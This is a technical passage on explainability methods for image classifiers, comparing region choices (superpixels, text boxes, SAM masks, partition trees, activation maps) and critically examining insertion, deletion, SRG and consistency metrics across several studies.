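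They ranked explanation methods on 100 photographs under 40 test conditions, which combined five replacements for the hidden regions, four numbers of regions and two networks. The conditions produced 17 different rankings when the most important regions were hidden first, and 23 when the least important were hidden first. A researcher could therefore have chosen conditions that favoured a particular method. SRG produced seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

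The insertion score minus the deletion score equals SRG only if both use the same replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion but started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, because an oval region restored onto a plain canvas might look like a balloon. Starting from the blurred copy raised every method's insertion score, so insertion scores from different papers are seldom comparable.

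### Agreement between repeated runs

Consistency needs no hiding test. One runs LIME several times on the same picture with new random samples and compares the rankings, usually with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j \delta_j^2}{d(d^2 - 1)},$$

where $\delta_j$ is the difference between region $j$'s ranks in two runs and $d$ is the number of regions. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones average 0. If one run ranks the dog's regions face, body, sky and the next face, sky, body, the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5, even though both runs put the face on top.

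This formula weights all regions equally, so a segmentation that produces dozens of irrelevant regions, whose order is mostly noise, scores lower on consistency even if the top five never change.

The segmentation has to stay fixed between runs, or the two lists would rank different regions. Tan and colleagues therefore fixed quickshift's random seed, so that any instability came from the sampling. When someone runs the default software twice, both the segmentation and the sampling vary. *SAM*, a 2020 study of how sensitive explanation methods are to their settings, found that LIME's maps often change with the random seed and the number of samples.

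### Taking the methods apart

LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE differ in several respects at once, so comparing the complete methods can't show which difference matters. Pihlgren and Främling separated the methods into stages and recombined these into over 300 pipelines. They explained the top predictions of three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. This took nearly a billion classifier calls.

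The segmentation was either a 7 by 7 grid or SLIC with 49 starting centres, so the number of regions was about the same and mainly their shape differed. The edges of every hidden region faded into the surroundings. The fade also allowed a second way of displaying the scores, in which a pixel in the middle of a region gets almost exactly that region's score and a pixel near a border gets a blend of the neighbouring regions' scores.

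Two of the formulas weren't covered in the dog example. Prediction difference analysis (PDA) takes the original output minus the average output with a region hidden. Contextual importance and utility (CIU) uses the range of the outputs instead of their average. The table gives the average SRG in per cent. "Extremes first" means starting with pictures that have very few or very many regions hidden, as KernelSHAP does by default.

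| Sampling | Altered pictures | CIU | PDA | LIME | KernelSHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Random | 400 | | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Extremes first | 50 | | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Extremes first | 400 | | 9.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| Extremes first | 4,000 or 8,000 | | 14.7 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |
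| One region hidden | at most 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| One region visible | at most 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

With 400 or more random pictures, the choice of formula changes the score by less than two points. Some of this agreement follows from algebra. In the dog example, LIME's equal-weight scores were RISE's averages shifted and doubled, so both ranked the regions identically, and SRG depends only on the ranking.

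The clearest exception is random sampling with 50 pictures, where LIME and KernelSHAP fall to 6.8 while the two averaging formulas reach 16.0. A surrogate for 49 regions has 49 coefficients and an intercept, so it has as many unknowns as there are pictures and can match every output exactly. Any joint effect that a linear model can't represent then becomes an error in the region scores. An exact fit is the same under any weighting, which would explain why LIME and KernelSHAP got identical results. R² would be close to 1 for these explanations, even though they are the worst in the table.

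The formula also matters when the most extreme pictures come first. With 400 pictures chosen this way, PDA gets 9.0 and KernelSHAP gets 17.3. So the finding that the formula hardly matters holds for random sampling with enough pictures, but less well in other cases.

Pihlgren and Främling also averaged the results by segmentation:

| Regions | Scores assigned per | CIU | PDA | LIME | KernelSHAP | RISE |
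|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 grid | region | 11.6 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| 7 by 7 grid | pixel | 14.4 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | region | 15.7 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | pixel | 16.8 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

These rows use a Gaussian filter for the fade. RISE's original method of enlarging a coarse grid gave results within 0.3 points of the grid rows. CIU's averages are lower partly because the experiment never combined it with random sampling.

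SLIC scores higher than the grid in every column. Excluding CIU, its lead is 2.2 to 2.9 points with one score per region, about twice the spread between the formulas. With per-pixel scores, the lead shrinks to between 1.0 and 1.6 points, roughly the same as that spread. Blending the scores near borders seems to partly correct for misplaced borders, which would help a grid more than SLIC. Both effects are much smaller than that of sampling, since raising the number of random pictures from 50 to 400 increases LIME's score from 6.8 to 24.1.

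The two segmentations had about the same number of regions, so this is decent evidence that following colour edges improves the ranking somewhat, at least on ordinary photographs with fairly large regions. The size of the benefit probably depends on how the method uses the regions. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the choice of superpixel algorithm had "minimal effect" in its method, which averages a network's gradients within each superpixel. There the regions only group values computed from the original picture, whereas in LIME they also determine which altered pictures the classifier receives.

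### Scanned documents

Colour edges are a poor guide to a printed page because nearly everything on it is black on white. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested whether regions designed for documents suit LIME better. They trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 greyscale scans of 16 document types from RVL-CDIP. They then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused.

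Quickshift and SLIC provided the superpixels. For the alternatives, text-recognition software drew a box around each piece of text, and LIME used either these boxes alone or the boxes plus grid cells covering the rest of the page. The comparison also included a plain 4 by 4 grid without boxes. LIME blacked out hidden regions, fitted a linear surrogate with no penalty, and used between 100 and 8,000 altered pictures.

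The table gives their averages, with one column added. If insertion and deletion used the same black replacement, insertion minus deletion is the SRG.

| Regions | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
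| 4 × 4 grid, no boxes | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Boxes, rest of page in one piece | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
| Boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

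Quickshift, LIME's default, does badly. Its insertion score is almost as low as its deletion score, so the order in which the regions disappear hardly matters. The deletion score of 0.073 looks excellent by itself, but the network seems to lose confidence when any part of the page turns black.

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that explanations become more stable and faithful when the regions match the document's structure. They also argue that coarse grids may mix useful evidence with background, citing a deletion score of 0.389 for the plain 4 by 4 grid. However, their results table lists the grid's score as 0.126, only slightly worse than SLIC's 0.089, so the argument has little support.

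That plain grid is the biggest problem for their interpretation. It cuts every page at the same places, through words, tables and signatures, yet it's the most consistent of the nine segmentations and has a higher R² than either superpixel algorithm. It also has only 16 regions.

### How far the number of regions explains the results

In the four rows that combine text boxes with a grid of 4 by 4 or finer, the boxes stay the same while the number of cells grows. Consistency falls at every step, from 0.843 to 0.615, and drops below SLIC's once the grid reaches 10 by 10. When Telnoff and colleagues plotted individual pages, stability also declined as the number of regions rose. They recognise that segmentations with many regions need more samples, but they attribute the advantage of their own regions to what the regions mean as well as how many there are.

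A rough calculation shows how much the number alone can do. Suppose a linear surrogate can account for 30% of the variance $V$ in the classifier's outputs, however the page is divided, and the region scores scatter around zero. When coin tosses decide which regions are visible, a region with score $\beta$ contributes $\beta^2/4$ to the variance. The mean squared score must therefore be $4 \times 0.3V/d = 1.2V/d$. The remaining 70% acts as noise, and in an equal-weight regression on $n$ pictures it gives each score a random error with variance of about $4 \times 0.7V/(n-d) = 2.8V/(n-d)$. The expected correlation between two runs is then

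$$\frac{1.2/d}{1.2/d + 2.8/(n-d)} .$$

| Regions | 1,000 altered pictures | 8,000 altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

With more regions, the scores get smaller, while the random error stays the same or grows. The figures are only a guide, because the calculation uses an ordinary correlation rather than a rank correlation, and real region scores needn't scatter around zero. But the calculation doesn't depend on what the regions contain, and its first column still resembles the pattern on the documents. Rashid and colleagues got nearly uniform scores from finer quickshift regions, which is a related effect.

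R² also depends on the number of regions, but misleadingly, because a regression with more coefficients fits its own data better even when the coefficients mean nothing. With 300 regions, 1,000 pictures and no penalty, it reaches an R² of about 0.3 on pure noise. If Telnoff and colleagues measured R² on the pictures they used for the fit, as is usual, this could explain why R² rises from 0.244 to 0.285 as the grid gets finer, even though the explanations become less consistent. It could also explain why quickshift gets a higher R² than SLIC.

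Blücher and colleagues compared the effects of region number and shape in ordinary photographs. They hid random regions and recorded how much of the original label's probability remained on average. Varying the number of regions between 10 and 500 typically changed this average by 0.074. Changing the shape between squares, SLIC superpixels and outlines drawn by a modern segmentation network changed it by 0.037, with the number of regions held near 75. Changing what replaced the hidden regions had the largest effect, 0.188. These figures describe the altered pictures, not the quality of any explanation, but LIME derives its explanations entirely from such pictures.

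Boxes with a 10 by 10 grid perform almost exactly like SLIC on all four measures, so adding correct text boxes to a fine segmentation doesn't help much. But the boxes alone do much better than the plain grid on insertion and deletion, where the difference between the two scores is 0.733 for the boxes and 0.463 for the grid. This result is the best evidence in the table that the boxes fit what the network uses. The number of regions probably doesn't explain it, since a full page usually contains more than 16 pieces of text.

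Adding the rest of the page as a single extra region leaves every text box unchanged, but insertion falls from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rises from 0.031 to 0.359. Insertion minus deletion is then negative, which is worse than a random order, although R² rises slightly and consistency falls only from 0.933 to 0.875. Perhaps hiding the whole background changes the page so much that the boxes' scores become meaningless, or perhaps the table contains an error. Either way, the high scores of the boxes alone depend on how LIME treats the rest of the page. The boxes have firmer support from a separate test on identification codes, which researchers had independent reasons to believe the networks used.

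A fair test would compare text boxes with SLIC using the same number of regions on each page, much as Pihlgren and Främling matched SLIC with a grid. It would also treat the background the same way for both.

### What the scores leave out

A high consistency score shows that random sampling has little influence on the ranking. A program that ranked regions by their distance from the centre of the picture would score a perfect 1 without ever running the classifier. Consistency also varies with what replaces the removed regions. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes an experiment with ten runs on each of 100 pictures and the same superpixels throughout. Agreement on the top ten regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.889 for standard LIME, which uses flat patches, and 0.852 and 0.723 for two versions with generated fillings. Standard LIME's higher score doesn't show that flat patches are the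 best way to remove evidence.

Insertion and deletion scores involve the classifier, but they also depend on the size of the regions. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if it detects a small stamp and 0 otherwise, and the stamp lies entirely inside one region that the explanation correctly ranks first. The deletion score, averaged over the steps, is 1/17 (0.059) with 16 regions and 1/101 (0.010) with 100. The explanation with smaller regions gets the better score, although both identify the right region. If the horizontal axis measures the hidden area instead of the number of regions, a tight region around the stamp scores better than a loose one for the same reason.

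These tests also hide parts of the picture in much the same way as the explanations they judge, so part of any fall in the output may again be due to missingness bias, an objection that *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) raises in other terms. Sharing this operation also gives some explanations an advantage. When Blücher and colleagues filled gaps from the surrounding colours during the test, Shapley values computed with the same filling reached an SRG of 0.47, while those computed with a flat mean colour reached 0.40. The best method of any other kind scored 0.35, so Shapley values led even without the matching fill.

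Using the same replacement method in both LIME and the deletion test can also conceal an error completely. A deletion test that replaces regions with their mean colour would confirm LIME's score of 0 for the evenly red car door, because the replacement again leaves the picture unchanged.

The two tiger classifiers, one that detects stripes and one that detects orange, are a harder case because they return the same output on every composite of the photograph. If the test uses the same regions and replacement as the explanation, insertion, deletion, SRG, R² and consistency are calculated from outputs on those composites. Both classifiers therefore get the same scores on all five, and improving these scores cannot establish vocabulary match.

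Telnoff and colleagues note that insertion and deletion scores don't measure whether the regions mean anything to a human reader, and the plain grid's results support this. Pihlgren and Främling add that nobody knows whether SRG corresponds to usefulness to people. They also doubt that it can fairly compare maps of different kinds, since people are likely to interpret a few large patches differently from a smooth heatmap. Schallner and colleagues instead compared segmentation algorithms on malaria images by how well the superpixels matched the relevant areas, and an algorithm can do well on that measure without doing well on SRG.

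## Regions from object-segmentation models and hierarchies

An algorithm that groups pixels only by colour and position cannot reliably separate a dark dog from a dark sofa or keep a zebra's stripes together. A network trained to outline objects can often do both, so several explanation methods now take their regions from such networks. Other methods arrange regions in a tree, so that an explanation can start with a few large regions and divide the important ones further. The resulting regions are usually easier to recognise than those produced by quickshift, but it is much less clear that they match what the classifier responds to.

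### Object masks in LIME

Segment Anything (SAM), a network Meta released in 2023, takes a point in an image and returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object at that point. It doesn't classify the object. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces LIME's usual segmentation algorithm with SAM and calls the result DSEG-LIME.

The software prompts SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points and gets back masks that are often nested, such as those of a car and its doors. It discards masks of fewer than 500 pixels. For each pair of remaining masks, it computes $|s_1 \cap s_2| / |s_2|$, the share of $s_2$ that lies inside $s_1$. If this share is high enough, $s_2$ goes below $s_1$ in a tree, so a jacket ends up below the person wearing it. The masks at the top of the tree become the regions, and pixels that no mask covers join the nearest region. LIME then runs as usual on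 these regions.

For more detail, the user can ask for a second round, in which the software divides the highest-scoring regions into the smaller masks inside them and runs LIME again. On a photograph of an airliner, the first round highlighted the whole plane and the second its fuselage. The classifier labelled a picture of a horse-zebra cross "zebra" with a probability of 0.17. The first round highlighted the whole animal and the second only parts with zebra-like patterns, which is a much better clue to why the classifier ranked "zebra" above "sorrel". A banana had no smaller masks inside it, so both rounds gave the same explanation.

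Knab and colleagues tested the method on 97 real images from the ImageNet and COCO datasets and three generated images. They explained the predictions of EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, and compared SAM with the four usual superpixel algorithms. SAM produced an average of 21 regions per image, and they tuned the other algorithms to produce about as many, so the number of regions can't explain the differences in results. Each explanation used 256 altered images with mean-colour replacement and highlighted at most three regions. The table gives the results with standard LIME.

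| Result | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label stays when only the highlighted regions are visible (of 100) | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Label changes when the highlighted regions are hidden (of 100) | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Highlighted share of the picture | 17% | 15% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Seconds per explanation | 28.5 | 16.1 | 28.6 | 15.9 | 15.7 |

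SAM is far ahead in the second row but slightly behind watershed in the first. The limit of three regions probably explains much of this. If a dog covers six superpixels, LIME can highlight at most three of them, and hiding those may leave enough of the dog for the classifier to keep the label. SAM tends to put the whole dog into one region, so hiding that region can remove it entirely.

The results of the second round fit this reading. After the important objects had been divided into parts, hiding the highlighted regions changed the label in 45 pictures, compared with SLIC's 39. Showing only those regions preserved it in 63, compared with SLIC's 74. The lead also depends on the network:

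| Network explained | Label stays: SAM | Label stays: SLIC | Label changes: SAM | Label changes: SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 77 | 74 | 72 | 39 |
| ResNet-101 | 48 | 42 | 56 | 40 |
| Vision transformer | 37 | 27 | 82 | 74 |
| ConvNeXt | 46 | 43 | 67 | 64 |

SAM is ahead in every row, but for ConvNeXt the lead is three pictures out of 100 on both tests, which could easily be chance.

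#### Better scores from worse regions

Knab and colleagues also tried DETR, an older object-detection network, on 50 of the pictures. Its regions often didn't correspond to anything a person would recognise, but hiding the highlighted ones changed the label in 34 pictures, compared with 21 for SLIC. The simplest reason is that DETR's explanations covered more of the picture, 34% on average compared with SLIC's 15%, and hiding a third of a picture often changes its label. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that the regions are meaningful.

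Area alone doesn't explain this, though. With SAM 2, a newer version of SAM, the label also changed in 34 of the 50 pictures, while the explanations covered only 16% of the image area. Hiding the region inside an object's outline disrupted the classifier far more than hiding a nearly equal area of superpixels. This is decent evidence that, in pictures with a prominent object, much of the information EfficientNet-B4 needs lies inside that object's outline.

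On Knab and colleagues' version of the deletion score, SAM scored 1.12 with standard LIME, worse than SLIC's 0.81, but between 0.44 and 0.50 with three modified versions of LIME. For the other segmentations, the version of LIME made almost no difference. The paper doesn't explain SAM's gap between standard and modified LIME, which appeared on all four networks.

SAM can also fail to divide an image. It returned a single region for a photograph of a hermit crab that hardly stood out from the sand, so LIME had nothing to compare. SLIC did divide the photograph, which allowed a partial explanation. Knab and colleagues recommend their method for everyday pictures and expect traditional algorithms to do better where recognising the relevant features takes specialist knowledge.

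### Shapley values for object masks

*Explain Any Concept* (2023) also uses SAM's masks as regions but gives each one a Shapley value. Estimating these values requires scoring many altered pictures, which is slow with a large network, so for each photograph the method fits a faster stand-in for the classifier. A linear layer takes the list of visible regions and predicts the activations that the network would pass to its final layer, and the network's own final layer turns these into scores. Once fitted, the stand-in can score another combination of regions with very little computation.

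The Shapley values then describe the stand-in, so their accuracy depends on how closely it matches the network. A linear layer followed by the network's linear final layer adds up one number per region. Until the last step converts these sums into probabilities, the stand-in therefore can't represent an increase in score that occurs only when two regions are both present, such as the one for the dog's face and body. Unlike LIME, the method also needs access to the inside of the network.

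Knab and colleagues compared the two SAM-based methods on 50 pictures, with a ResNet as the classifier.

| Result | DSEG-LIME | Explain Any Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Label stays when only the explanation is visible (of 50) | 20 | 35 |
| The same test with a different background (of 50) | 10 | 1 |
| Label changes when the explanation is hidden (of 50) | 27 | 38 |
| Highlighted share of the picture | 25% | 11% |
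| Seconds per explanation | 8.0 | 326.7 |

Explain Any Concept does better on the first and third tests while highlighting less than half as much of the picture. Its advantage disappears when the background changes. The same explanations preserved the label in 35 pictures with one filling but only one with the other, so this kind of test can't be used to rank the methods without a good reason to prefer one filling. The 327 seconds is also surprisingly long for a method designed to save computation.

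Both methods depend on SAM's first set of masks. If an important area has no mask of its own at any level, neither can give it a separate score.

### Owen values

A tree of regions can avoid this problem because an explanation method can keep dividing a region for as long as that seems worthwhile. This requires a scoring rule that handles nested groups, such as the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1977. It averages over only the orders in which each group's members appear consecutively, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders of the regions.

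Suppose the dog photograph has four regions, the face, the body, a ball and the sky, and the score for "dog" follows the rule

$$f = 0.1 + 0.6\,\text{face} + 0.1\,\text{body} + 0.12\,(\text{face} \times \text{body} \times \text{ball}),$$

with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden, as before. The ball matters only as part of a complete scene with the whole dog. The tree first separates the dog from its surroundings, then divides the dog into face and body and the surroundings into ball and sky.

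Four regions can appear in 24 orders, but only eight of these keep each group's regions together. The ball is credited with the bonus of 0.12 when it appears after both the face and the body. This happens in the four of those eight orders that start with the dog, so the ball's Owen value is 0.12 × 4/8 = 0.06. Over all 24 orders, the ball comes last of the three in only a third of them, so its Shapley value is 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.04.

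A different tree gives different values. Suppose the face and ball are in the left half of the picture, the body and sky are in the right half, and the tree first splits the picture into these halves.

| Region | Shapley value | Owen value, dog and surroundings | Owen value, left and right halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Body | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Ball | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
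| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column adds up to 0.82, the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full picture and the blank one. The choice of tree can also change an explanation. Here, changing the tree doubles or halves the ball's score, even though the classifier, the four regions and the replacement stay the same. The Owen rule divides a joint bonus equally among the groups involved before dividing it within each group, so a region that shares its group with another contributor gets less of the bonus.

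Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the rule for trees in which every branch splits in two. Let $Q$ be the set of pixels already visible, and let branch $T$ split into $T_1$, which contains pixel $i$, and $T_2$. Then

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1).$$

At each split, the other branch is either completely visible or completely hidden, and the two cases count equally. When a branch can't split any further, its pixels share the change in the output equally:

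$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \frac{f(Q \cup T) - f(Q)}{|T|}.$$

Each additional level of the tree roughly quadruples the number of altered pictures. A complete tree with 64 regions at the bottom requires 2,730 altered pictures, not counting the full and blank ones. Computing exact Shapley values for those regions would require about 10¹⁹.

### A tree built from colours

SHAP's image tools already compute Owen values on rectangles, repeatedly halving each one along its longer side. The cuts don't depend on what the image shows, so isolating a dog can take many cuts. Rashid and Amparore's team replaced the rectangles with a binary partition tree, an older structure from image processing.

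The construction starts with single pixels and joins two neighbouring regions at a time until one region covers the picture. At each step it joins the pair with the lowest value of

$$\text{(squared colour ranges)} \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

all measured on the region that would result. The colour range is the gap between the highest and lowest value in a colour channel. If two patches of sky together span a range of 10 in every channel, and a patch of sky and a dog's ear together span 100, joining the sky to the ear costs 100 times as much for the same area and perimeter. The area factor keeps the tree balanced.

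ShapBPT then starts with the whole picture and repeatedly divides the region with the highest total score. Each division takes two more classifier calls, and the method stops when it reaches a preset number of calls. It uses the classifier's outputs to choose among possible cuts that are determined by the image's colours. Unlike LIME, ShapBPT can therefore keep dividing a region that turns out to matter.

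Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with SHAP's rectangles, LIME on quickshift regions and several gradient methods, using between 100 and 1,000 classifier calls. Their seven experiments covered ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, object detection, facial attributes such as eyeglasses, and defects in hazelnuts. On average across the experiments, ShapBPT beat the rectangles on insertion, deletion and overlap with human-drawn object outlines. On the 574 photographs for ResNet-50, the rectangles did slightly better on insertion and worse on deletion.

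Colour edges are useful for finding objects. In a separate check on 100 photographs, removing colour from the joining rule reduced the best overlap with the object by 24%, and removing the perimeter reduced it by 4%.

One experiment replaced the neural network with an ideal classifier whose output is the visible share of the object's outlined area. ShapBPT reached a given accuracy with far fewer classifier calls than the method using rectangular regions. Because each visible object pixel adds the same amount to the output, a region's Owen value is the share of the object inside it, whatever the tree. The only error comes from spreading a region's score evenly over pixels inside and outside the object. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a tree's cuts approach the object's outline, and it shows that ShapBPT does well when the classifier relies on the object itself.

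### A tree built from the classifier's scores

Unlike ShapBPT, *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) lets the classifier influence which regions the tree contains. The method divides the image along strong edges, shows the classifier each piece with a mean value everywhere else, and joins neighbouring pieces whose scores are most similar. It repeats this for four or five levels and then computes Owen values on the tree.

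Similar scores are a reasonable clue that pieces belong together, but they miss evidence that counts only when pieces are combined. If a classifier recognizes a road sign only when both halves are visible, each half alone scores 0, and so does a patch of sky. Under the joining rule, the sky is then as good a match for one half of the sign as the other half is. The scores also come from images with nearly everything hidden, where missingness bias is likely to be strong.

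Zhou and colleagues claim that their trees guarantee a form of consistency, in which a classifier that recognises a dog in a small region also recognises one in every larger region containing it. The proof assumes that a joined region scores about the average of its parts. In the original dog example, the face alone scores 0.7 and the body alone 0.2, but together they score 1.0, not 0.45. The proof also assumes that the parts have nearly equal scores, but the joining continues until one region covers the whole picture, so at some point it must join the dog to its background, however different their scores.

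The method was tested on ImageNet photographs with object outlines, again with a ResNet-50. The strongest competitors in the table were ordinary SHAP and h-SHAP, another hierarchical method.

| Agreement with the object | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the explanation's weight on the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
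| Agreement with the box around the object | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| Seconds per picture | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

O-Shap has a clear lead only on overlap with the outline, and it agrees least with the box of the three methods. All three measures give higher scores for finding the object, whether or not the classifier uses it. Zhou and colleagues also list a measure of how the prediction changes when parts of the picture change, but their results table doesn't include it. The table also omits Owen values on rectangles and SLIC regions. The paper shows only example heatmaps for those, so it has no measurements to support its central claim that the new trees are better than the old ones.

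### Shapes from level sets

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) builds its tree from brightness. For each grey level, the method marks every pixel darker than that level, then fills the holes in each connected patch of marked pixels to give a shape. It does the same for brighter pixels, which produces many shapes in total. Any two of them are either separate or nested, so they form a tree, called the tree of shapes. For example, a white clock face might contain its dark numerals, which contain small bright holes.

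Each shape gets one of eight size levels and a label from a short list (elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex). KernelSHAP then scores the shapes directly, without Owen values. The sizes and labels allow an explanation in words, such as "a large elongated structure and a small circle support the prediction". Because the labels mean the same thing in every image, a user can also add up the scores over a whole class. In satellite images of industrial zones, for instance, complex shapes provided the strongest evidence.

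A pixel stays visible if any shape that contains it is switched on, so hiding a numeral changes nothing while the clock face around it is visible. Pixels outside all the shapes are never hidden, so evidence there can't get a score.

The comparison covered ImageNet photographs, galaxies, satellite images (EuroSAT), birds on land or water (Waterbirds) and microscope images of tissue, and the results are averages over three networks. Each cell gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better).

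| Method | ImageNet | Galaxies | EuroSAT | Waterbirds | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.292 / 0.656 | 0.191 / 0.622 | 0.416 / 0.562 | 0.444 / 0.834 | 0.240 / 0.377 |
| KernelSHAP, 50 SLIC regions | 0.223 / 0.736 | 0.138 / 0.776 | 0.364 / 0.616 | 0.337 / 0.890 | 0.157 / 0.445 |
| Owen values, rectangles | 0.280 / 0.847 | 0.083 / 0.843 | 0.384 / 0.683 | 0.280 / 0.889 | 0.143 / 0.552 |
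| ShapBPT | 0.175 / 0.792 | 0.074 / 0.811 | 0.330 / 0.633 | 0.292 / 0.907 | 0.139 / 0.452 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.126 / 0.876 | 0.116 / 0.876 | 0.116 / 0.885 | 0.257 / 0.889 | 0.144 / 0.820 |

MorphoSHAP has the best insertion score on four collections and the best deletion score on three. Its lead is largest on the satellite images, where fields and buildings have sharp edges. The comparison with SLIC is the most informative because KernelSHAP computes the scores in both cases, so the main difference is the regions. MorphoSHAP's shapes score better than SLIC's superpixels on nine of the ten measures and worse by 0.001 on the tenth. The shapes also overlap, so a pixel can receive credit from several of them, and the gain may come partly from the finer ranking of pixels this allows.

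The table also reports an outside test of ShapBPT, though by a rival team. Compared with rectangles, the colour-based tree has a better deletion score on four datasets and a worse insertion score on four. On insertion minus deletion, it is ahead by 0.05 on ImageNet, practically level on EuroSAT and Waterbirds, and behind on the galaxy and tissue datasets. These results fall far short of the consistent advantage that Rashid and colleagues reported.

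Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective when a classifier relies on fine texture. The geometric labels make this limitation hard to notice. "Elongated" describes the outline of a region that the software found without using the classifier. If hiding a river lowers the score, the classifier may be responding to the river's length, or just as well to its colour or the smoothness of the water.

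### Regions from the classifier's own activations

All these methods find the initial regions without using the classifier. Another approach takes the regions from the classifier's own activations. Each channel in a convolutional network responds to a learned pattern, and its activations form a coarse map of where that pattern occurs. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid.

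Score-CAM, a method from 2020, enlarges each of these maps to the size of the picture and uses it as a soft mask, so that the picture stays visible where the channel is active and fades elsewhere. The classifier scores each masked picture, and Score-CAM uses the scores as weights to add the maps into one heatmap. The maps serve as regions that the network itself produces.

Regions drawn from a network's own channels are more likely to match the features it detects. If a network has a channel for rails, the rails can form a region even though no segmentation algorithm would isolate them. Two networks that respond to different things also get different regions for the same photograph, as they should. But an active channel may not affect the label being explained, so each region still needs a score for its effect on that label.

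The drawback is that these regions are harder to interpret. For a 224 by 224 picture, each grid cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the enlarged maps are blurred and seldom follow an outline. Many channels respond to patterns that have no name, or to several unrelated ones. A person who sees a soft blob over a dog's shoulder and part of the sofa can't tell what it represents. The method also needs access to the network's internal values, and it doesn't work on a classifier that has no such maps.

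Even regions from the right channels wouldn't distinguish the two tiger classifiers, one of which detects stripes and the other orange. A channel may be specific to stripes, but a mask made from it covers the striped fur, so fading everything else leaves both the stripes and the orange visible.

In Prabhakaran and colleagues' table, Score-CAM does worse than KernelSHAP with SLIC regions on all ten measures. The two methods differ in how they compute scores as well as in their regions, so this result doesn't settle whether activations make poor regions. A fairer test would run KernelSHAP twice, once with regions made by grouping cells with similar activations and once with the same number of grid squares.

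### Borrowed outlines

The main objection to object masks is that another model determines the units. SAM learned to reproduce outlines that people accept as separate things, without any input from the classifier being explained. When an explanation highlights a perfectly outlined car, readers may conclude that the classifier recognises cars. A ragged superpixel would at least look doubtful, but clean outlines look equally convincing whatever the classifier uses, even if its weights are random.

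Suppose a classifier detects a car maker's badge and ignores the rest of the car. The badge covers 400 pixels and the car covers 40,000. DSEG-LIME discards the badge's mask because it has fewer than 500 pixels, so the badge becomes part of the car's region and the explanation highlights the whole car. This explanation would pass the tests that Knab and colleagues used, because hiding the car changes the predicted label and showing only the car preserves it. Measured by overlap with the car's outline, it would score 1, while a correct explanation that highlighted only the badge would score 0.01.

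An explanation can miss context in a similar way. When SAM leaves the wet sand around a bird's feet without a mask, those pixels join the nearest region, which may well be the bird. A classifier that relies on the sand would then seem to rely on the bird. Object masks do reveal context that has a clear outline. In one of Knab and colleagues' examples, the explanation for "land mammal" highlighted both a deer and the mountain behind it.

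Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works, and write that no LIME-based method assumes a perfect match between its regions and the model's. They take the automatic scores as confirmation that the explanations closely reflect the model's behaviour. In one test, a related network, EfficientNet-B3, was given only the highlighted regions and produced the same label as EfficientNet-B4 in 64 of 100 cases with SAM and 54 with SLIC.

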